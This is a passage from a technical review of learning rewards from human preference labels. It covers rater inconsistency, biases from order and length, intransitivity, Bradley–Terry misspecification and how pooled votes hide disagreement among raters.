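The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then matched prompts whose lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

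Both rates count some differences in scores that may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, so in the other 71 the person was scoring two different answers. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent PluriHarms pairs, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which the paper's later analysis counts as correct. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. A wider search with the same similarity threshold found 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent.

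Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases from PRISM in which a person had scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Because the selection left out smaller differences, these cases show that people can contradict themselves badly but not how often they do.

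Three of the PluriHarms pairs make the same request in different words, as judged by a single researcher. For these pairs, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Differences of more than 30 points were common for the reactor prompts (24%) and for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app (22%), but not for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). The average scores of the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so many raters may have seen a real difference between them.

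Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency differently, dividing the variance of each person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance of that person's scores on randomly chosen prompts. They then removed everyone whose ratio was above the median. The remaining raters scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those removed.

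This measure can penalise careful raters. Prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are, so someone who distinguishes between them will tend to have a higher ratio than someone who gives every prompt about weapons a 95. The researchers also simulated majority votes among five randomly drawn raters. Using only the less variable raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the more variable ones changed it on 11. Some of these verdicts were probably so close that any change of raters could have reversed them.

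All these results concern scores, not comparisons, and the PluriHarms scores are for prompts, not model outputs. A person may score answers more generously one day than the next and still prefer the same one. Comparisons avoid that problem, though the 68% retest rate suggests that they are also far from perfectly repeatable.

### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues explain the contradictions with two ideas from research on surveys and decisions, non-attitudes and constructed preferences. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference reflects considerations the person cares about, but the person forms the judgement on the spot,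 so it depends on what comes to mind.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 repeated cases as non-attitudes, including all 18 that involved greetings, thanks and other generic exchanges. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled view. In one case of a constructed preference, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54; the answer could seem balanced or evasive. The researchers relied partly on their own judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the content, so the classifications can't show that the raters had none.

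The Bradley–Terry model can handle some of this behaviour. A rater with no opinion who flips a coin acts as if the reward difference were zero, and with enough labels the model learns that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. Non-attitudes do more damage when something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, influences the rater's choice, because the labels then contain a pattern unrelated to quality.

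The strongest of several replies that Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that richer choice models, with separate parameters for each rater and question, could account for the inconsistencies. They answer that the remedy depends on the type of failure, since a developer should discard a non-attitude but rewrite a question whose wording sways people. The two positions are compatible, because a richer model needs repeated or reworded questions to estimate its extra parameters.

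Rating errors average out over many labels only if they are independent. Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies, but in the study they persisted among people who passed attention checks, and they varied with the wording and subject. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen them out in advance.

They estimate that repeating 5% of questions would add 5% to the cost. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but with 20 repeats the standard error of the agreement rate is about 10 percentage points, which is barely enough to distinguish a rater whose true rate is 68% from one who answers at random. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models. They also argue that human feedback remains central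 to safety and personalisation, even as training relies more on checkable answers.

### Order, wording and other options

To measure the effects of order and presentation, Broukhim and colleagues had 94 people score pairs of chatbot answers to 100 PRISM prompts. Each person either read or listened to the answers, one after the other. The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and longer answers also scored higher. Scores didn't drift over the 20 prompts each person judged, even though people worked faster as they went on.

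A developer can correct for answer order by randomising it and adding a constant to the Bradley–Terry model for whichever answer comes second. Length is harder to correct for, because raters may really value a fuller answer, as the rater in the two-feature example does.

Using more raters also helps, but only with errors they don't share. The reliability of a single reader's score was 0.24, so about a quarter of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. Averaging about nine readers raised the reliability to 0.74. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, preferences estimated from random halves of the labels agreed with a reliability of about 0.97. They would agree just as closely if every rater shared a bias towards long answers.

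Raters sometimes agree very closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses, and the average correlation between raters was 0.967. Such correlations depend on the responses as well as the raters, because people agree more easily when the responses vary widely in quality.

Whether people read or hear answers can change which one they prefer. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, readers and listeners judged identical words, but the two groups gave the higher average score to the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Close pairs explain some of the disagreement, since agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with clear winners. In a separate statistical test, however, the effect of listening still varied between prompts by more than chance would explain.

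Simple changes in the wording or display of a question can also shift raters' preferences, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which Wu cites. Some rewordings change what raters are asked to judge. Coyne contrasts asking which output best fits company policy with asking whether most people would find an output offensive. A rater could sensibly favour different outputs under these two instructions, so a developer who pools the labels is mixing two reward functions.

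There is less evidence about whether a rater's choice between two answers, A and B, changes when other answers are shown. Researchers could test this by asking raters to compare A and B alone, then again with a third answer on the screen. Ghafouri and colleagues mention older psychological research in which irrelevant alternatives influenced people's choices. The same effect could influence rankings such as those for InstructGPT, where raters judged each pair with other answers present.

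### Testing for cycles

If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the preferences form a cycle, which no set of rewards can reproduce without errors. But a rater whose underlying preferences are transitive will also produce some cycles by mistake. If three answers have equal rewards, the three labels form a cycle 25% of the time. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, the labels form a cycle 13% of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, associates cycles with near-ties and clusters of inconsistent labels. At least the association with near-ties is consistent with cycles caused by mistakes.

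A proper test therefore looks at choice probabilities instead of single labels. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) uses a minimal condition: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. The Bradley–Terry model implies this. It also implies a stronger condition, noted in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), that under the same premise A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The model is stricter still, because reward differences add up and so the first two win rates determine the third exactly.

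Toyoda notes that failing to find a violation doesn't prove that people's preferences are transitive, since there may be too few data to reveal one. His test therefore assumes that transitivity fails until the labels show otherwise. His simulations use between 100 and 900 labels for every pair, far more than the single label that a pair in a preference dataset often gets.

Even a confirmed violation needn't mean that the rater is irrational. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) distinguishes a person who has one fixed ordering but makes errors from a person who switches between several orderings. Suppose a rater judges by accuracy, tone or brevity, each a third of the time, and these criteria rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB respectively. Each ordering is transitive, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI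 decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) therefore tests such mixtures of orderings separately from Toyoda's condition.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles of this kind from existing ratings by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. This shows that changing criteria can produce cycles, but it doesn't show that raters often change criteria. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Researchers have more data on AI judges. The same paper reports an intransitivity rate of 2% for one set of labels from GPT-4o. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found violations of the stronger condition in nearly all its tests of language models, and no single ordering with independent errors could explain them. Neither result measures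 how often such violations occur among human raters.

A developer could look for cycles in an individual rater's labels (A over B, B over C, C over A), as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes. The method assumes that the rater applies the same criteria throughout, which is reasonable for a question about grammar. When the instruction is just to pick the better chatbot answer, a cycle may only mean that the rater judged one comparison on accuracy and the next on tone.

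## What happens when the model of the rater is wrong

People contradict themselves often enough that the Bradley–Terry model is unlikely to describe them exactly. If no reward function can reproduce a rater's real choice probabilities, the model is misspecified, and more labels don't fix that. The posterior still narrows, but around the reward function whose predictions come closest to the rater's choices, and that function may be far from the rater's actual reward function.

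### A rater who sometimes tosses a coin

Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The rater tosses a coin on 20% of comparisons and follows the Bradley–Terry model on the rest, so the better answer wins with probability

0.8 × σ(reward difference) + 0.1.

A beats B 80.5% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 88.6% of the time. A developer who doesn't know about the coin converts these rates into log-odds and gets reward gaps of 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. But reward gaps add, so the first two put A 2.83 above C, and no Bradley–Terry reward fits all three pairs.

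Maximum likelihood and Bayes' rule both converge on the best-fitting reward, called the pseudo-true reward. It minimises the average KL divergence between the real and predicted choice probabilities. The average is over the comparisons the developer chose, so a different mix of comparisons gives a different reward. In the table, half of the remaining labels go to A–B and half to B–C.

| Share of labels on A–C | Fitted gap, A–B and B–C | Fitted gap, A–C |
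|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 2.83 |
| One third | 1.21 | 2.43 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 2.08 |
| True rewards | 2 | 4 |

A developer can detect this problem by comparing the same three pairs many times. With about 150 labels on each pair, the mismatch between 2.83 and 2.05 is two standard errors. Preference datasets often have far fewer labels per pair, and sparse comparisons can hide the problem completely.

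They can also put answers in the wrong order. Suppose two more answers, D and E, have rewards of 3 and 1.5, and the developer compares only A with C, D with E, and E with C. The fitted gap between A and C is 2.05. The fitted gaps between D and E and between E and C are each 1.12, which puts D 2.24 above C and therefore above A, although the rater values A more. The model fits the choice rates for all three pairs perfectly, so the labels contain no sign of the error. If the developer compared every pair equally often, coin tosses at a constant rate would shrink the gaps but preserve the order.

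### Confidence in the wrong reward

When each pair gets a third of the labels, 100 labels in the expected proportions give posterior odds of about 170 to 1 for the best-fitting reward over the rater's true one. After 300 labels, the odds are about 5 million to 1. The true reward fits worse because the model of the rater leaves out the coin tosses, so the true reward predicts far fewer mistakes than the rater makes.

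Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove the general result for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. If a single parameter value minimises the KL divergence, the posterior concentrates on that value. The posterior also becomes approximately normal, as it does under a correct model. Its covariance after n observations is approximately V⁻¹/n, where V is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at the minimum. Shen and colleagues state a version for comparisons in their work on merging specialist models. Their posterior concentrates on the weights and temperature with the lowest expected log-loss, which are the user's own if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

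A more flexible reward function doesn't solve the problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show that the posterior behaves the same way in models with infinitely many parameters. In the three-answer example, the error is in the curve that turns rewards into choices. Every answer already has its own reward, so a larger network couldn't fit the rates any better.

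Misspecification in Brunel's sense, where the prior excludes the truth, has a similar effect. In the two-feature example, suppose a developer rules out a negative brevity weight and asks both kinds of question equally often. The posterior then concentrates at (1.67, 0), on the edge of the permitted region, instead of at the true weights, (2, −1).

The posterior can also have the wrong width. Across repeated datasets, the maximum likelihood estimate varies with covariance

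V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n,

where J is the covariance of the slope of one observation's log-likelihood. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. Under a correct model, J equals V and the expression reduces to V⁻¹/n, the posterior's covariance. Under a wrong model the two can differ, and a 95% credible interval then fails to contain even the best-fitting value 95% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes data with a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, the 95% interval for the mean contains it only 67% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval almost always contains the mean and is twice as wide as necessary.

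For the coin-tossing rater, the 95% interval for the A–C gap has nearly the right width but is centred near the wrong value. When each pair gets a third of the labels, the interval contains the best-fitting value of 2.43 about 94% of the time. After 3,000 labels it is roughly 2.43 ± 0.15, which excludes the true gap of 4.

Dependent labels distort the width much more. If a dataset contains four copies of every judgement and the developer counts them as separate, the interval is half as wide as it should be and its coverage again falls to 67%. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) also finds that credible sets can be too narrow or too wide. The sandwich formula and refitting the model to resampled data, the approach *Variational bagging* (2025) builds on, can each correct the width, but neither moves the centre of the interval to the true reward.

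### Hard comparisons and biased ones

Random guesses by raters distort the learned reward more when they are concentrated on certain answers. Suppose A is the best of three answers but too technical for most raters to judge. Raters choose A over B and A over C 51% of the time each, and B over C 99% of the time. If the developer compares every pair equally often, the fit ranks answers by their overall share of wins, which is 74% for B and 51% for A. The best-fitting rewards are 1.47 for B, 0.78 for A and 0 for C, so the learned reward puts B first even though A wins a majority against both of the others.

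A systematic bias can reverse the estimated order of two responses even if the developer asks about only that pair. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but B is longer, and hurried raters give it an extra 1.5 for looking thorough. They pick B 62% of the time. After 100 labels the developer estimates that B is better by 0.5 ± 0.4, and after 10,000 labels by 0.5 ± 0.04.

If raters give the same credit for length in every comparison, a Bradley–Terry reward that includes this credit reproduces all their choices exactly. The model is therefore correctly specified in the statistical sense, and no test of fit can detect the bias. This is an example of the earlier problem that labels alone can't separate what people want from how they choose.

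### When a wrong model still gives the right policy

A developer may need only the best policy, and some errors in the reward don't change which policy is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which errors are harmless when the data are demonstrations. Its main case is a learner that assumes the expert is noisily rational, an assumption that plays the same role for actions as the Bradley–Terry model does for comparisons.

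This learner finds the right optimal policies if and only if the real expert takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally (Theorem 56). An expert who acts at random 20% of the time still meets this condition. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the temperature (Theorem 57). A learner that assumes a perfect expert can't tolerate any error in that assumption (Theorem 58).

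The condition in Theorem 56 doesn't carry over to comparisons. In the example with the technical answer, the best answer wins most of its comparisons with each rival, but the fit still ranks it second. A demonstrator chooses among all the actions at once, so the most frequent choice identifies the best one. Comparisons give a separate result for each pair, and the fit has to combine these results into a single ranking.

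Skalse and Abate also find that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong (Theorems 63 and 74). This happens because the terms that potential shaping adds to the reward cancel only under the expert's own discount factor. If the expert's factor is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.89, entering a state with a potential of 1,000 appears to earn an extra 10. The potential can be arbitrarily large, so no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. The same is true of errors in the assumed dynamics of the environment (Theorems 62 and 73). The discount factor problem does not arise when raters judge chatbot answers as a whole, since this involves no discounting.

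Skalse and Abate also prove that, under any continuous model of the expert, small changes in behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward (Theorem 72). The proof relies on people with very weak preferences, who act almost exactly like people with the opposite weak preferences, so a slight change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate consider such rewards unlikely and suggest excluding them.

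*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, also for demonstrations, but begins with a worst case. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, it constructs a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The construction alters the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. A driver, for example, might be unusually likely to turn the wheel by 12.381 degrees but not by 12.382.

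They then rule out such spikes by requiring the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour.

A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter bound on the error in the reward. The condition can fail in ordinary situations, such as a simple navigation task that Hong and colleagues describe. In their experiments with gridworlds and a Lunar Lander game, small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the reward, whether the bias was simulated or derived from real people's play.

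The same kind of bound holds for comparisons with unlimited labels, so we can check it on the coin-tossing rater. For a pair with a true gap of 2, the KL divergence is 0.024 and c is 0.105, which limits the error in the gap to 0.67. The actual error is 0.58. For a gap of 4, c falls to 0.018 and the limit rises to 3.7, while the actual error is 1.95. The bound is weakest for lopsided pairs because the logistic curve is nearly flat there, so a small error in the predicted probability corresponds to a large error in the reward.

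*Human irrationality* (2021) tested much larger errors in simulation. Treating short-sighted or otherwise biased people as noisily rational made the inferred reward far worse. But in many cases, assuming the right kind of bias gave much better results, even when its assumed strength was wrong. Results on typical rewards can therefore be far better than a theorem about the worst possible reward suggests.

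### Does any departure require n² labels?

Misspecification might also slow learning. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that the slowdown is abrupt. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and n answers have rewards at least Δ apart, ranking them takes on the order of n log n/Δ² labels. Let γ be the largest difference between a real choice probability and the best-fitting model's prediction. Under Guo's theorem, the number of labels required jumps to at least the order of n²/γ² for any γ above zero.

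The formula can't be right for small γ, because it gives a larger number of labels as the departure from the model shrinks. In Guo's simulations, 1,847 labels were enough for 100 answers when γ was zero. If γ were 0.0001 and the pairs were fairly even, the labels would be so similar to those at zero that any method's chance of success would fall by less than one percentage point. Yet the formula gives about a trillion labels, up to a constant factor.

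The proof doesn't establish the theorem either. The version in the appendix derives a lower bound of log n/(4γ²) and then equates it with n²/γ². For 100 answers and a γ of 0.1, the first expression is 115 and the second is a million. According to the appendix, the n log n rate also still applies when γ is below Δ/n, which contradicts the claim about every γ above zero.

Guo's argument also assumes an adversary who chooses the noise on each pair to hide the true order. Ordinary carelessness increases the number of comparisons needed by much less. If a rater chooses at random 20% of the time, ordering two close answers takes about 1/0.8², or 1.6, times as many direct comparisons, regardless of how many other answers there are.

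Guo argues that real datasets fall in the n² regime by converting a reported agreement score of about 0.65 (a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance) into a γ of 0.08 to 0.12, but gives no derivation. Agreement doesn't determine γ, because raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a γ of zero, also disagree often. The coin-tossing rater in the three-answer example has a γ of only about 0.03, because the best-fitting reward accounts for most of the tosses.

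The Bradley–Terry model needs fewer labels because comparing A with B and B with C also provides information about how A compares with C. If raters' choices had no such structure, the developer would have to learn the majority preference for each pair separately, and 100 answers form 4,950 pairs. Guo's upper bound, which comes from comparing every pair on the order of log n/γ² times, makes sense in this setting if γ is the margin by which each majority exceeds 50%.

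### Remedies and their costs

A developer can add an error rate to the choice model, as Christiano and colleagues did with their 10%. The correct rate recovers the true gaps, but a wrong one can make the estimates worse than having no error rate at all. If the rater chooses at random 20% of the time and the developer assumes 10%, the model estimates the gaps of 2 and 4 as 1.65 and 2.56, which is closer than the 1.42 and 2.05 it gives with no error rate. If the rater never chooses at random and the developer assumes 20%, the model estimates the gap of 2 as 3.7 and the gap of 4 as infinite, because it can't produce a win rate above 90%.

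Near-ties are almost useless for measuring the error rate, since a reward gap of 0.5 with raters choosing at random 20% of the time gives nearly the same choice probabilities as a gap of 0.4 with no random choices. The developer therefore needs pairs in which one answer is obviously better. If raters pick the worse answer in 100 of 1,000 such pairs, the estimated rate of random choice is 20%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Applying this estimate to hard questions assumes that raters are equally careless on them. Adding an error rate also makes the log-likelihood non-concave, so fitting is harder and Brunel's theorem no longer applies.

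Another option is a loss function that is less sensitive to stray labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes Identity Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly with a squared loss that pulls the chosen answer's margin over the rejected one towards 1. If A beats B with probability p, the best margin for that pair alone is 2p − 1, so even unanimous labels produce a margin of 1 instead of infinity.

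If the rater decides 20% of labels by coin toss, 2p − 1 is multiplied by 0.8 for every pair. When each answer has its own reward, this shrinks all the fitted rewards by a fifth and leaves their order unchanged, whichever pairs the developer asks about. However, this loss distorts the fitted rewards even when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the five-answer example, it puts D 1.27 above C and A only 0.96 above C, even if the rater never tosses a coin.

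The most thorough remedy is to give up scalar rewards. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, which models the probability that one answer beats another and looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. In the example with the technical answer, that policy always gives A. If three answers beat each other in a cycle with equal margins, it gives each of them a third of the time. A general preference model can represent such cycles, but it has many more quantities to estimate. For 100 answers, an unrestricted model has 4,950 separate probabilities, while a reward model has only 99 reward gaps. A general preference model also doesn't score answers individually, so a developer can't use it to discard every answer below a fixed standard.

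None of these remedies corrects the bias towards length. Raters still choose the longer, worse answer 62% of the time, so a policy that wins the most comparisons gives that answer. To correct the bias, the developer needs evidence beyond these labels, such as comparisons in which the better answer is already known.

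## When raters disagree with one another

Two raters can each follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and still have different reward functions. Developers usually pool everyone's labels and fit a single reward function, which treats differences in taste as mistakes. More labels make this fit more precise, but they may never be enough to identify the mix of tastes that produced them.

### An even vote has several explanations

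Suppose half of the raters prefer answer A to answer B by 3 units of reward, and the other half prefer B by the same amount. Each rater picks their own favourite 95% of the time, but the pooled vote is 50–50, just as it would be if every rater were indifferent. A developer could please nearly everyone in the first case by giving each person their favourite, whereas with indifferent raters it makes no difference who gets which answer.

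Pooled votes can be even on every question at once. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes a population in which half the people have one list of weights and the other half have the same weights with the signs reversed, such as (2, −1) and (−2, 1) in the two-feature example. If one half picks an answer with probability p, the other half picks it with probability 1 − p, so every pooled vote is even. One comparison per person therefore can't identify the mix of reward functions, no matter how many people take part.

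Raters may also have preferred not to choose at all. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe each question by three numbers:

- μ is the share of votes for A minus the share for B.
- τ measures persistent disagreement. It is the variance, across raters, of each rater's own average answer, counting A as 1 and B as −1.
- α is the share of responses that would be abstentions or ties if the interface allowed them.

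Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. When the vote is even, τ and α can be any two non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1. Both are 0 if every rater has the same evenly balanced, noisy preference. τ is 1 if the population is split between people who never waver, and α is 1 if nobody wanted to choose.

Asking the same people twice reveals τ, because

(how often two raters disagree) − (how often a rater contradicts themselves) = τ/2.

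In the split population above, two raters disagree 50% of the time, but a rater contradicts their own earlier answer only 9% of the time, so τ is 0.82. In the indifferent population, both rates are 50%. The formula assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so raters who remember their first answer will seem more firmly divided than they are.

Letting raters abstain measures α directly. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who must decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise, or ask for more information. The developer's decisions were near chance with forced choices alone, and reliable only with both repeated questions and abstentions. When raters are split almost evenly, about 100 people must answer a question twice to measure τ with a standard error of 0.1, so a developer could do this only for a sample of real questions.

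### Three options, or many answers from one person

A choice among three answers can also reveal the mix. Add an answer M that everyone places halfway between A and B.

| Question | Half prefer A by 3, half prefer B by 3 | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Best of A, M and B | 41%, 18%, 41% | 33% each |

Someone who picks M as the best of three must rate it above both A and B. Pairwise comparisons pooled across people don't show how one person's preferences fit together in this way. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) finds the same limit when rewards vary between people according to a normal distribution. Choices among three can show whether people who like one answer also tend to like another, but pairs can't.

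Raheja and Pochhi state the general result in their survey and credit it to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is the one by Chidambaram and colleagues. It restates a theorem that the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in 2012. Unlimited people, each making one choice, determine the whole distribution of weights if

- each person's reward is linear in known features, and choices follow the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several options;
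- the distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails (normal and uniform distributions both qualify);
- the features of the answers vary freely over a region that includes zero;
- the prompts and answers people see are unrelated to their tastes;
- each person chooses among at least three answers.

A developer can satisfy the fourth condition by assigning prompts to raters at random. The condition is likely to fail when people judge answers to their own prompts, because lawyers, for example, ask more legal questions and may also want a different kind of answer.

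The survey goes too far in calling rankings of three or more answers "necessary", because Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied comparisons between two answers determine a person's weights. With 4,096 features, this takes at least 4,096 different questions per person, and many answers to each. Much less data can be enough under stronger assumptions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that two comparisons per person identify the mix of types under mild structural conditions on a linear model.

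### What a single fitted reward represents

Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 6. The share of votes for A is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−6) = 0.53,

while the average reward difference is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2.

The fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.12, although B is better by 1.2 on average. The logistic curve flattens, so a very strong preference affects the vote little more than a fairly strong one. Even if the minority preferred B by 600, A would still win 53% of the vote. Other populations with quite different average preferences produce the same vote.

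| Population | Votes for A | Better on average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.12 | 53% | A, by 0.12 |
| 60% prefer A by 2, 40% prefer B by 6 | 53% | B, by 1.2 |
| 47% prefer A by 6, 53% prefer B by 2 | 53% | A, by 1.8 |

No method can determine from these votes alone which answer is better on average across raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for raters who never make mistakes. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the result to any continuous choice model in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

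Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if each answer has its own reward and the developer compares all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating another answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its real share. The predicted share rises with the answer's reward along a curve that is the same for every answer, so an answer with a larger share of wins always has a higher reward. This is why the technical answer in the previous section came second even though it won a majority against each rival. If developers first reduce each pair's votes to a single majority label, the fitted reward instead ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule.

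Borda count ranks answers in the same order as the average reward when people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. The two rankings can differ when a few people care intensely about one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Poorer students may then miss out on money they need for college, just to spare the majority a little reading.

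Borda count also favours compromises. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people love long summaries, one third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count.

The result depends on the developer's choice of comparisons as well. In another of their examples, two equally large groups give these rewards:

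| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers in the comparisons and the other two appear equally often, answer 2 ranks first. If answer 3 makes up 4%, answer 1 ranks first, even with unlimited labels. The researchers also estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 of them and the top-ranked option for 136.

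Borda count describes the fit when each answer's reward can vary independently, but real reward models score answers using shared features. Halpern and colleagues report that a linear reward can then rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may reverse this one. Richer features don't fully solve the problem, because pooled votes can form cycles like those of the rater who switched between criteria. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that features too coarse to tell the answers apart can hide such a cycle, which finer features expose. On several datasets, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

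### How much a pooled fit can hide

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes and fits one Bradley–Terry reward to their pooled votes. The fitted weights were close to zero. The mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled votes, but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. If these are errors in choice probabilities, the typical error is about 9 percentage points for the population and about 25 for a member of either group. As the difference between the groups was increased from 0 to 3 on the paper's scale, the ratio of within-group to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32.

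A developer who checks the reward model only against pooled votes would miss most of this error. The paper's main claim is that pooled comparisons can't identify the groups at any sample size, and the proof by Chidambaram and colleagues is better evidence for it than the simulations. The simulations don't support the claim by themselves, because one reward function would predict two opposed groups badly even if the developer knew exactly who belonged to each.

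The paper recommends that researchers who say their methods serve diverse users should disclose the make-up of the subgroups, the posterior within each one, the size of the identification gap, and how much the results depend on the assumed mix. The last item matters because the votes don't distinguish between mixes, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

### Modelling groups and individuals

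One remedy is to assume that raters belong to a small number of hidden groups. Chidambaram and colleagues start with one copy of a language model per group. From each rater's labels, they calculate the probability that the rater belongs to each group. They then retrain each group's copy, weighting each rater's labels by the probability that the rater belongs to that group, and repeat both steps.

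They tested the method on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one label per person. When people chose between two phrases, the method predicted the choices of the opposed personalities with 52% and 55% accuracy. When people chose among three, accuracy rose to 58% for both. Models trained with each person's true type reached 76% and 77%. The third option helped, as the theorem suggests, but the groups were still hard to learn, even though they are identifiable with unlimited data.

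Adding groups can reduce bias, because each group's reward blends fewer different tastes, but it increases variance, because each reward is estimated from fewer labels. By the rule of thumb given earlier, dividing 100,000 labels equally among ten groups raises the typical error of a reward with 4,096 features from 0.40 to about 1.3, even if the developer knows every rater's group.

Fitting a separate reward model for each person removes the bias from grouping people together, but hardly anyone supplies enough labels to fit one. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that instead build each person's reward from a few components shared by everyone. With ten components and 100 labels from one person, the same rule gives an error of about 0.6. If someone's taste isn't a combination of the shared components, these methods will learn the wrong reward for them however many questions they answer.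 Priors learned from other users carry a similar risk.

### Estimating the average

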